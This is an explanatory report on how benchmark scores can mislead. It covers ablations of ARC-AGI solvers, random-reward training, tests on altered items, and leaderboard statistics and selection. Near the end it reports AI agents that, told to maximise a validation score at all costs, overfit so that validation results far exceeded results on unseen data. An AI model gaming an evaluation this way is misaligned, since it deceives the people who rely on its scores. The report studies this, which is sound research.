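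Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. HRM's developers enlarged the training data by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. They made the same change to a puzzle and its answer, so the answer was guaranteed to stay correct, which is rarely true of edits to text. At test time, the model attempts many altered versions of a puzzle, reverses the alteration in each answer, and submits the most common result.

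ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, first ran HRM on 100 hidden tasks, where it scored 32%, 9 points lower than on the public tasks. ARC Prize calls this drop larger than usual but notes that nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. It would have expected a score of about 10% or less from a model that had merely overfitted the public tasks. With only 100 hidden tasks, the score has a standard error of almost 5 points.

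ARC Prize tested the claim about HRM's design by replacing its network with a plain transformer of the same size and keeping everything else the same. The transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may account for some of the gap. HRM's less publicised practice of feeding its answer back into itself for correction mattered far more. Allowing one correction instead of none raised accuracy by 13 points.

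Augmentation was essential too, but the developers used more than they needed. Training with 300 altered versions of each task worked nearly as well as with 1,000, and 30 came within 4% of the best performance. The altered versions helped more during training than in the final vote. ARC Prize could not fully separate these two uses because HRM can only handle alterations that were used in training. The vote could therefore include fewer versions than training did, but not more.

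The most revealing ablation changed which tasks the model trained on. The original training set contained the demonstration pairs of 960 tasks: 400 from the benchmark's training portion, 160 from a related benchmark, and the 400 public evaluation tasks on which the developers measured the score. When ARC Prize trained on the demonstrations of the 400 evaluation tasks alone, accuracy was still 31%, so most of the performance came from fitting the network to the tasks it was scored on. The other 560 tasks added about 10 points, some of which may reflect having more data.

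Training on the demonstrations is not leakage, because every solver receives them as part of the question and HRM never trained on the answers to the test grids. The run on hidden tasks supports this, since those answers were not available online. But HRM has to be trained on a new puzzle's demonstrations before it can solve that puzzle. Readers who are told only that it scored 41% after training on about 1,000 tasks will probably assume that it learned general skills from those tasks and was then tested on new ones.

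### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplifies HRM's design and has only 7 million parameters. According to ARC Prize (2025), it reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a slightly different version, which ARC Prize had released for verification, on the 400 public evaluation tasks.

TRM scored 40.00% with a vote over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, and 29.25% with a single attempt at the unaltered puzzle. The vote therefore accounts for 43 of the 160 tasks it solved. Comparing either score with that of a model that answers once would confuse how good the model is with how much computation it may use per puzzle.

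This experiment measures only how much the vote adds to a model already trained on altered puzzles. To study the effect of augmentation during training, the researchers trained two new models, one with 1,000 alterations and one with none. They stopped after 0.3% of the normal training schedule, when neither model could solve 1% of the tasks on its first attempt, so the comparison is weak evidence about finished models.

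TRM receives an identifier with each puzzle. In another experiment, researchers replaced it with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero. The model may have failed because it had lost its only information about the rule, which is a simpler explanation than that it had stored the answers under the identifiers. At test time, HRM, on which TRM builds, receives only the identifier and one grid to transform. It does not receive the demonstrations again, and a person would also need those to work out the rule.

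Roye-Azar and colleagues also reject the idea that the identifiers leak answers, since evaluation tasks don't share identifiers with the tasks in the training portion. They suggest that each identifier retrieves a small program for its task, which the rest of the network then carries out, but they didn't look inside the network to check this. Both they and ARC Prize reasoned from what the models receive in training, without searching for leaked answers. ARC Prize has since warned that models can overfit even hidden tasks if these closely resemble public ones.

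### Random rewards and Qwen2.5-Math

In 2025, a control arm caused a dispute that researchers have still not settled. It concerned reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common method, GRPO, then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

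Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Which answers earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
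| Answers that matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so at most 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on rewarding the right answers. Without the random-reward run, a developer would have attributed the whole gain to rewarding right answers. Random rewards improved Llama and OLMo 2 models only slightly or made them worse. On AIME 2025, a contest held after the models' training data cutoff, the useless rewards changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

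Shao and colleagues believe that random rewards strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. The researchers produced much of the gain without training by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, which raised accuracy by 15 points.

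The proposed explanation for why random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits is clipping, a safeguard that limits how much training can change a token's probability. Random rewards push a probability up as often as down. Once it rises above the upper limit, clipping cancels further upward pushes, so only downward ones remain. Below the lower limit, only upward pushes remain. If the limit is a relative change of 20%, a token that started at 50% is pushed back down above 60% and back up below 40%. A token that started at 85% can't reach its upper limit of 102%, so clipping can only push its probability up, which makes common habits more common.

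### Does leakage explain the gain?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept this account of clipping but argue that clipping mainly brings back memorised answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none.

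This is strong evidence that MATH-500 leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, but it does not show that the leak caused the gain. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on them. Its results improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. They conclude that the effect disappears without leakage. But their experiment changed more than the leakage. The new problems were long calculations with decimal answers, which are a different task from competition problems. The researchers also had to replace the usual reward of 0 or 1 with a sliding scale, because the model almost never got the exact answer. Random rewards might fail on such problems even for a model that had never seen MATH-500.

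Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score was misleadingly low. Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat format, which they had not learned, than without it. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the models already had without that format. Practice with the format is therefore another possible source of the 21.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several such papers. They argue that a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat the base model prompted with a few worked examples.

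Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose with clipping switched off. Shao and colleagues had found the opposite in their main comparison, although accuracy in their other runs without clipping rose or fell by chance. Chen and colleagues also found that random rewards improved a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, but not the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test. They conclude that the effect of random rewards depends on how strong a model is on the problems in question.

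Chen and colleagues' evidence against leakage is weaker than this suggests, because they acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their mathematical argument also explains only why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, not why they would improve it. Suppose the model generates G answers to a problem and c of them are correct. With accurate rewards, the total push towards the correct answers, before dividing by the standard deviation, is c(G − c)/G. For 16 answers, this is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The paper shows that random rewards lose exactly this amount on average, so a strong model loses less and trains more smoothly. But the average push that remains is zero for both strong and weak models.

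Later evidence supports both sides. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo. LiveMathBench scores improved only marginally, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that useless rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task where it almost never wrote code, so a habit of writing code cannot explain every case. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

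Leakage probably contributed to the gains on MATH-500, since Qwen could reproduce much of the test from memory, but nobody has measured how much it contributed. The disagreement matters less than it may seem for judging a score, because Shao and colleagues themselves write in the 2026 revision of their abstract that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

### What the designs can separate

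The studies differ in what the researchers changed, and this limits which causes they can tell apart.

| Study | What changed between arms | What it separates | What remains mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates of half a benchmark | The training examples | Memorised items from a gain across the benchmark | Duplication, practice with that kind of puzzle and the teacher's influence |
| HRM | The network, tasks and number of alterations | The design of the network from the rest of the method | Learning from other tasks and having more data |
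| TRM | The inputs and votes of a finished model | The vote from a single attempt | What augmentation contributed during training |
| Random rewards | The rewards | Information in the rewards from other effects of training | Leaked problems, existing habits and practice with the format |

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates by adding a known number of them. Their experiment does not measure how much of Olmo 3's published score comes from duplicates already in its data. That would require removing those duplicates and retraining the model, and the filters that could remove them miss most of them.

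In the random-reward experiments, the suspected cause lies in the base model's pretraining, which none of the experimental conditions changed. Comparing Qwen with Llama does not isolate this cause, because the two differ in far more than their exposure to MATH-500. A direct test would pretrain two copies of one model, one with the benchmark and one without, and then train both with random rewards. Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained models with known numbers of copies of the full MATH test set, but those models were too small to solve the problems without having seen them. A useful test would need a model that can solve many of the problems without having seen them, so it would be far more expensive than any of the experiments in the dispute.

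## Testing the model on new and altered questions

An ablation study changes the training data and keeps the test fixed. Reviewers and customers usually can't retrain the model, but they can change the test questions in four main ways. The examples start from the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", which entails the hypothesis "The dogs are outdoors".

| Change | Example | A model that has learned the task | Warning sign |
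|---|---|---|---|
| New question of the same difficulty | A pair about cyclists in a park | Does as well as before | Accuracy falls |
| Small edit that changes the answer | The dogs run through a kitchen | Changes its answer | It keeps the old answer |
| Edit that leaves the answer the same | The dogs run across a meadow | Keeps its answer | It changes its answer |
| Removal of words the answer depends on | "Two are running through a" | Can only guess | It is right far more often than guessing allows |

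New questions remove the advantage of having seen the old ones, but they may contain the same cues if people write them in the same way. Edits that change the answer test for both memorization and reliance on cues, because the text the model memorized or responds to now points to the wrong label. Edits that preserve the answer show whether the model depends on particular wording. Removing words shows how much of a benchmark a model can solve without the information it is supposed to use, which may reveal more about the benchmark than about the model.

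### New questions of matched difficulty

A fall in accuracy on new questions means little if they are harder than the old ones. To prevent this, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that mirrors the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. Workers saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new one with the same number, without help from a language model. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. This step and a quality audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers dropped another 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

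Three checks compared the new GSM1k problems with those in GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen other people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 GSM1k problems in the same time. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets. However, these models are so weak that their scores could reveal only a large difference in difficulty.

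Accuracy on GSM1k was up to 8 points lower than on GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models learn enough arithmetic to solve new problems even if the old ones were in their training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, which fits this explanation because its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop doesn't mean that a model has only memorised answers.

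Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to lose more, but the Llemma models had trained on a few GSM8K problems and lost almost nothing. One of the largest drops came from a model that gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model built on machine-written data, which may have passed on the reasoning behind GSM8K's solutions. Developers can also cause a drop by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that the new problems might be harder in a way nobody thought to match.

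Some later models still do worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2 to 7% for the SDAR-Chat models, one of which fell from 86.1% on GSM8K to 82.6% on GSM1k. The two sets contain different questions, so nobody can compare the results item by item, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points. The drop from 86.1% to 82.6% is therefore probably real, but a drop of 2 points could be chance. Current models may also have seen GSM1k, which Zhang and colleagues promised to publish by June 2025. A model that has trained on both sets could do equally well on both.

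### Small edits to existing questions

Editing old questions takes less work than writing new ones, and it lets the tester choose which cue to make unreliable. In HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but the premise often does not entail it. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not entail "The judge thanked the lawyer". *InterpoLated Learning* reports that BERT scored only 12 points above guessing on HANS after ordinary training.

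Contrast sets followed in 2020. Their creators make small changes to existing test items, usually to change the correct answer. The pairs that workers revised for Kaushik and colleagues follow the same principle.

It is best to score both versions of an item together. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* quotes a WinoGrande pair in which Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model must decide who always got the "easier" cases. The answer is Maria, but it becomes Sarah when "harder" replaces "easier". A model that ignores the changed word gives the same name both times and gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50% if the tester counts single items, but zero if the tester gives credit only when both answers are correct.

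GSM-Symbolic (2024) changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, which may change the numerical answer but not the steps needed to reach it. It reported lower accuracy on the altered problems. When *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the experiment, the difference was statistically significant for only 40% of the models. The accuracy of gemma-2b, a small model, fell from 19.0% to 12.0%, but after a correction for the number of tests, this drop was well within what chance could produce. Accuracy on the unaltered problems differed from the originally reported figures by up to 22 points, probably because the public versions of some models had changed.

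*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three models on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic, with and without written reasoning. In all six cases, accuracy on the altered problems was within 10 points of accuracy on the originals, which the paper presents as evidence against memorisation. But the largest drop on GSM1k was less than 10 points, so differences within that range do not rule out a modest effect of memorisation.

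Other edits make a problem harder even for a model that has never seen the original. For instance, GSM-Plus adds irrelevant information to some GSM8K problems. The SDAR-Chat model that scored 82.6% on GSM1k scored 75.9% on GSM-Plus, but the lower score does not show that it memorised more than its GSM1k result suggests.

### Removing words the answer depends on

People often cannot label an NLI pair once its nouns are removed. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) measured how much accuracy models keep on such pairs and tried to find out why. They tested eight language models and several older models fine-tuned for the task, such as RoBERTa. They mainly compared results on MultiNLI (MNLI) and ANLI, a benchmark whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. As a result, ANLI's hypotheses contain fewer cues.

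Accuracy on the original questions varies between models and benchmarks, so the researchers calculated the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

R = 100 × (perturbed − chance) / (clean − chance)

Here "clean" is accuracy on the original items, "perturbed" is accuracy on the altered ones, and "chance" is 33.3% for three labels. R is 100 when accuracy doesn't drop and 0 when the model does no better than guessing. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on MNLI, 55.6 points above chance, and had an R of 63 with nouns removed. Its accuracy without nouns was therefore 0.63 × 55.6 = 35 points above chance, or about 68%.

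| | MNLI accuracy (%) | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI accuracy (%) | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
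| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

With the nouns removed, all the systems that answer directly kept 36 to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference to the share kept. The larger OLMo 3 model scored 10 points higher than the smaller one on ANLI's original questions, but the two kept similar shares without nouns. Shuffling the words produced a similar gap between the benchmarks.

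### Correcting for answer bias

When a question no longer makes sense, a language model may give the same answer almost every time. With nouns removed from the MNLI items, Muse Glimmer gave its most common answer to 96% of them, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 87%, up from 52% on the original items. Accuracy then falls towards chance even if the remaining words still influence the model, because its bias towards one label outweighs their effect.

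Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculated each label's average score across all items, subtracted it from the label's score on each item, and chose the label with the highest result. Suppose a model gives "neutral" an average score of 5 and "contradiction" an average of 2. For one pair, it gives "neutral" 4.5 and "contradiction" 4. The uncorrected answer is "neutral", but "contradiction" is 2 points above its average and "neutral" is half a point below, so the corrected answer is "contradiction". The correction doesn't use the true labels. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI from 22 to 49.

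Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 returned no scores to correct, so Mistral's R of 36 on MNLI, the lowest among systems that answer directly, may be too low. The other seven systems kept 47 to 72%.

### Separating shortcuts from memory with 368 new items

MNLI has been public for years, so the models might recognise its items even without the nouns. The researchers searched the public training data of an earlier OLMo model for signs of this. They found the premises of about 70% of the items in ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia, but only 21% of MNLI's. If familiar text helped a model make up for missing words, accuracy should have fallen less on ANLI than on MNLI. Items with familiar premises also lost about as much accuracy as the others. Only 7 of 80 comparisons had a 95% interval that excluded zero, compared with about four expected by chance, and the differences went in both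 directions. The search covered only exact wording, so it could have missed paraphrased copies.

For a more direct test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 items that no model could have seen, using premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most items, Llama 4 Maverick or GPT-5.5, neither of which was tested, wrote the hypotheses in one of two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided well-known cues such as negation in contradictions. Another 52 items paired old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only the items everyone agreed on.

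If models do well on MNLI with the nouns removed because they remember its items, they should lose this advantage on all new items. If they use cues, they should keep the advantage on new items in MNLI's style and lose some of it on items without cues. The researchers also removed every word except nouns and verbs, which deletes "not", "no" and "never". This should reduce performance most where the cues had been helping.

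| R on the new items | MNLI's style (168 items) | Without the cues (148 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs left | 42–59 | 62–74 |

The results fit the shortcut explanation. When the nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the other items, and all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs kept less. Removing nouns also reduced accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on the MNLI-style items that a hypothesis-only classifier could label than on the rest of the MNLI-style items.

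The size of the effect is less certain. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gap between the two styles without nouns was only 4 points (53 and 49). Most items had a single annotator, none of the annotators was a native English speaker, and the hypotheses without cues were also longer. All the models answered the same items, so a peculiarity of those items could explain why the models agree. The new MNLI-style hypotheses also had stronger cues than MNLI's own. A classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the new ones correctly, compared with 54.3% on MNLI. Proebsting and Poliak found much the same with other machine-written hypotheses.

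The experiment therefore shows that all these models can use such cues, but not how much their MNLI scores depend on them. On MNLI itself, only Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models consistently lost less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier could label. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on those items without nouns. The researchers cannot rule out that the commercial models memorised parts of MNLI.

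A model that uses cues may still be able to do the task. Every language model scored between 93 and 98% on the new items without cues when all their words were in place.

A model can also keep its accuracy because it has already learned the answer. The researchers tested five models on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and removed the passages that contained the evidence. The models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than the majority baseline, so the models probably relied on medical facts they had already learned. A high R shows that a model did not need the missing words, but the tester still has to find out what it used instead.

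### The one model that reasons first

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, had almost as high an R on ANLI (38) as on MNLI (43). This could mean that reasoning makes a model less dependent on cues, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested it on only 400 items per task, so the 95% interval for its R on MNLI is roughly 30 to 56, and the gap between the benchmarks could be much larger. They also could not correct its answers for bias, a correction that more than doubled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI.

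On the new items, Grok followed the same pattern as the other models, with an R of 50 in MNLI's style and 42 without the cues. Grok differs from those models in more than its reasoning, so even a precise result would not show whether reasoning caused any difference between them. A better test would be to run several models on the same items with reasoning on and off.

### MaxxBench and altered coding tasks

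Small edits to a coding agent's tasks can show whether the model has learned to program or has become too used to particular tasks. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, alters 89 tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE. It changes a task's requirements or starting code, for instance by demanding lowercase filenames, and updates the solution and automatic tests to match. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE consists of 113 long software tasks whose authors wrote them from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects concerned. This makes accidental leakage into training data less likely, but developers can still train on similar tasks.

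*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* replicated the comparison with two models:

| Tasks solved per attempt (%) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8 | 83.8 |
| Altered tasks | 62.5 | 68.0 |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The researchers made four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they give less evidence than the same number of separate tasks. Even if each task counts only once, the standard error is about 7 points without pairing the tasks, and pairing would probably reduce it. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain both drops.

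Lo and Lo interpret the pattern as overfitting to familiar tasks, and the replication gives the same interpretation. But the scores may have fallen because the altered tasks are harder. Suppose an edit adds a requirement to a task, and a model that would have solved the original meets the new requirement 82% of the time. DeepSeek's score would then fall from 75.8 to about 62%, even if it had never seen a similar task. Kimi's score fell by nearly the same proportion, which is consistent with the edits making the tasks harder for every model, but also with both models being equally overfitted.

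Unlike the GSM1k study, the replication did not check whether the two versions were equally difficult. Experienced programmers could attempt both, or researchers could test a capable model trained before DeepSWE appeared. If that model's score also fell by about 14 points, familiarity with DeepSWE could not be the cause of its drop. Researchers could also add the same kinds of requirements to new tasks that no model had seen.

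An altered task can also become unfair if its tests check something the instructions don't mention. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found this fault in 25 of 98 tasks in SWE-Milestone, a different coding benchmark. The tests depended on names or file paths that an agent had no way to infer. Affected parts of the code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the fault. Ding found almost no such problems in benchmarks whose authors had written the tasks for their tests. DeepSWE's tests check what the program does rather than how the agent wrote it, which should help as long as any edits to the tasks preserve that property.

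When a model's score drops on altered questions, its wrong answers can distinguish memory from difficulty better than the size of the drop. In a Terminal-Bench experiment described in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker edited a task file to contradict one of the hidden grading rules that Kimi-K3.1-Pro had stated, and the model kept following the old rule. Greater difficulty alone would not make a model return to a rule that its instructions now contradict. Testers can look for the same pattern in simpler questions by counting how many wrong answers would have been right before the edit. With three NLI labels, about half of the errors would match the old label by chance, so only a much higher share suggests memory or a cue in the unedited text.

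### Reading the results together

A drop on new questions is easier to interpret if the developer also tests the model from before augmentation. In the NLI example, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 79.0% on the benchmark. Suppose the same two models score 67.0 and 73.0% on 1,000 newly written pairs. The baseline's 3-point drop suggests that the new pairs are slightly harder, unless the base model had already seen the benchmark. The augmented model drops 6 points, so the gain from augmentation shrinks from 9 points to 6. This 3-point reduction matches the effect of the suspected leaks in the ablation study. But it is only modest evidence, because each gain has a standard error of about 1 point, which gives the difference between them a standard error of about 1.4 points.

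If accuracy holds on new questions but falls on altered ones, a shortcut is a more likely explanation than leaked items. The new questions may contain the same cue as the old ones, while the edits break it. The developer should first check whether the baseline loses just as much accuracy on the altered questions. If it does, that would suggest that the edits made the questions harder or that the model had the shortcut before augmentation.

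If accuracy falls on neither new nor altered questions, the gain probably does not depend on remembered answers or on any cue that the edits broke. However, 200 new questions are too few to reliably detect a drop of 3 points. The model may also rely on a cue that nobody edited, so the developer should also remove words needed to answer the questions and check that accuracy then falls.

A gain that holds up in all these tests may still be limited to one kind of question, as Olmo 3's gain on MuSR may have been, so the developer also needs a control benchmark.

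## What a leaderboard result establishes

A leaderboard usually gives only a system's name, rank and score, with no ablation study, control benchmark or results on altered questions. A valid entry shows that one system, run in one way, got that score on one set of items. Any further claim, such as that the system is better at the task or would beat its rivals on other questions, is an inference.

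Even the narrow claim can mislead readers who mistake which system earned the score. In April 2025, Arena listed a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the released model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. Arena then added the released version to the leaderboard.

The way a system runs also affects its score. In a coding agent, the model reads files and runs commands through software called a scaffold, and a better scaffold can raise the same model's score. The Center for AI Safety ran every model with the same simple scaffold for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Commercial models can also change while their names stay the same, so *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) records a model version and test date for every row of its leaderboard.

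### Leads that chance could explain

A benchmark's items are a sample of the questions its creators could have asked. For a score p on n items, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. This formula assumes that the items are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a standard error that accounts for this grouping. If the 500 items came from 100 passages with five questions each, and results within a passage had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be 2.7 points.

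An item-by-item comparison can separate two systems even when their intervals overlap, as it did for the cleaned and full arms in the NLI example. Readers often treat such systems as tied, and they cannot make this comparison from a leaderboard that publishes only total scores.

If two systems' confidence intervals do not overlap, the difference between their scores is also significant in a paired test at the same confidence level, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports cases where a paired test found no significant difference between such systems. This would normally happen only if the paired test used a stricter threshold, such as one corrected for the number of comparisons.

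Ranking nine models involves comparing 36 pairs, and some of those pairs will differ by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU and corrected for all 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant, even though MMLU has about 14,000 questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) offers a single statistical model for comparing any number of systems, which accounts for the systems answering the same questions and for groups of related questions. Most benchmark results are reported without any significance test, according to the survey in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025).

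### Picking the best of many variants

Developers seldom submit the first model they train. Suppose a developer has 20 variants that would all score 80% in the long run, tests them on 500 items and submits the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard deviation of 1.79 percentage points, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The submitted score will therefore be too high by about 1.87 × 1.79 = 3.3 points on average.

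The true figure is usually lower, because variants of the same model tend to fail on the same items. An unusually easy set of items raises all their scores together and does not help any one of them win. If ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors, the expected inflation is:

1.87 × √(1 − ρ) × standard error

This gives a selection bias of 2.4 points for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.1 points for 0.9. The usual 95% interval does not account for this bias, so readers need to know how many variants the developer tried. Testing the winning variant on new questions removes the bias.

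If the variants differ in quality, the winner will probably be better than average, and part of its lead comes from quality. A single set of scores does not show how much of the lead is luck.

### Reusing a test set

Selection also happens when developers use test scores to choose settings such as the learning rate. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect with 36,000 models on five benchmarks. They tried 30 random combinations of settings and compared the one that did best on a validation set with the one that did best on the test set. They repeated this 30 times for each kind of model, with new splits of the data.

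Choosing on the test set raised the average test score of every kind of model. On CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, the gain was only 0.1 to 0.2 points. In 48% of the repetitions, both methods gave the same score, nearly always because they had picked the same combination. On MRPC, a smaller benchmark in which a model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. When every model was tuned on the test set, the rankings barely changed, and the top model stayed the same on each of the five benchmarks.

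Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and urge researchers to report it openly. But it can change the ranking when only some developers do it. On MRPC, DeBERTa leads RoBERTa when both are tuned on the same set. However, RoBERTa scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set, while DeBERTa scored 86.2% when tuned on the validation set, so RoBERTa would take first place if only its developers used the test set.

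The researchers also point out that the gain was mostly smaller than the variation between repetitions. A small gain can still matter, because averaging over many runs reduces random variation but does not remove a bias. Their experiment covers one random search with 30 combinations, whereas developers adjust their models in response to earlier scores, and research communities reuse a test set for years. Even then, the damage can be limited. Fregonara and colleagues cite studies that built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell, mainly because the new images differed from the old ones, but the models kept roughly the same order.

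Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a possible explanation, that successful strategies contain little information about the particular test. They had an AI agent develop models by trial and error, using scores on a validation set. A second agent then received only the training data and a summary of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, enough to name a network design and a few settings. The second agent largely matched the first agent's results, so the strategy could not have depended much on peculiarities of the validation set.

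The result changed when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. A short summary could not reproduce these gains.

Augmentation can resemble either experiment. Using test scores to choose between two paraphrasing models tells a developer very little about individual test items. Far more information about the test enters the training data when the developer reads the questions the model got wrong and generates thousands of similar ones. Neither study tested that practice, so their reassuring results do not extend to it.

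### Private variants on Arena

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names, and publishes scores only for models that become public. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this lets large companies pick the best of many scores. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4 and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic groups. They disclose that some of them work for Cohere, which competes on Arena.

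The two sides disagree most about how much selection can raise a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the result depends on how different the researchers assumed the variants were, and that they confused luck with real differences in quality, which a benchmark is supposed to find. In Arena's simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

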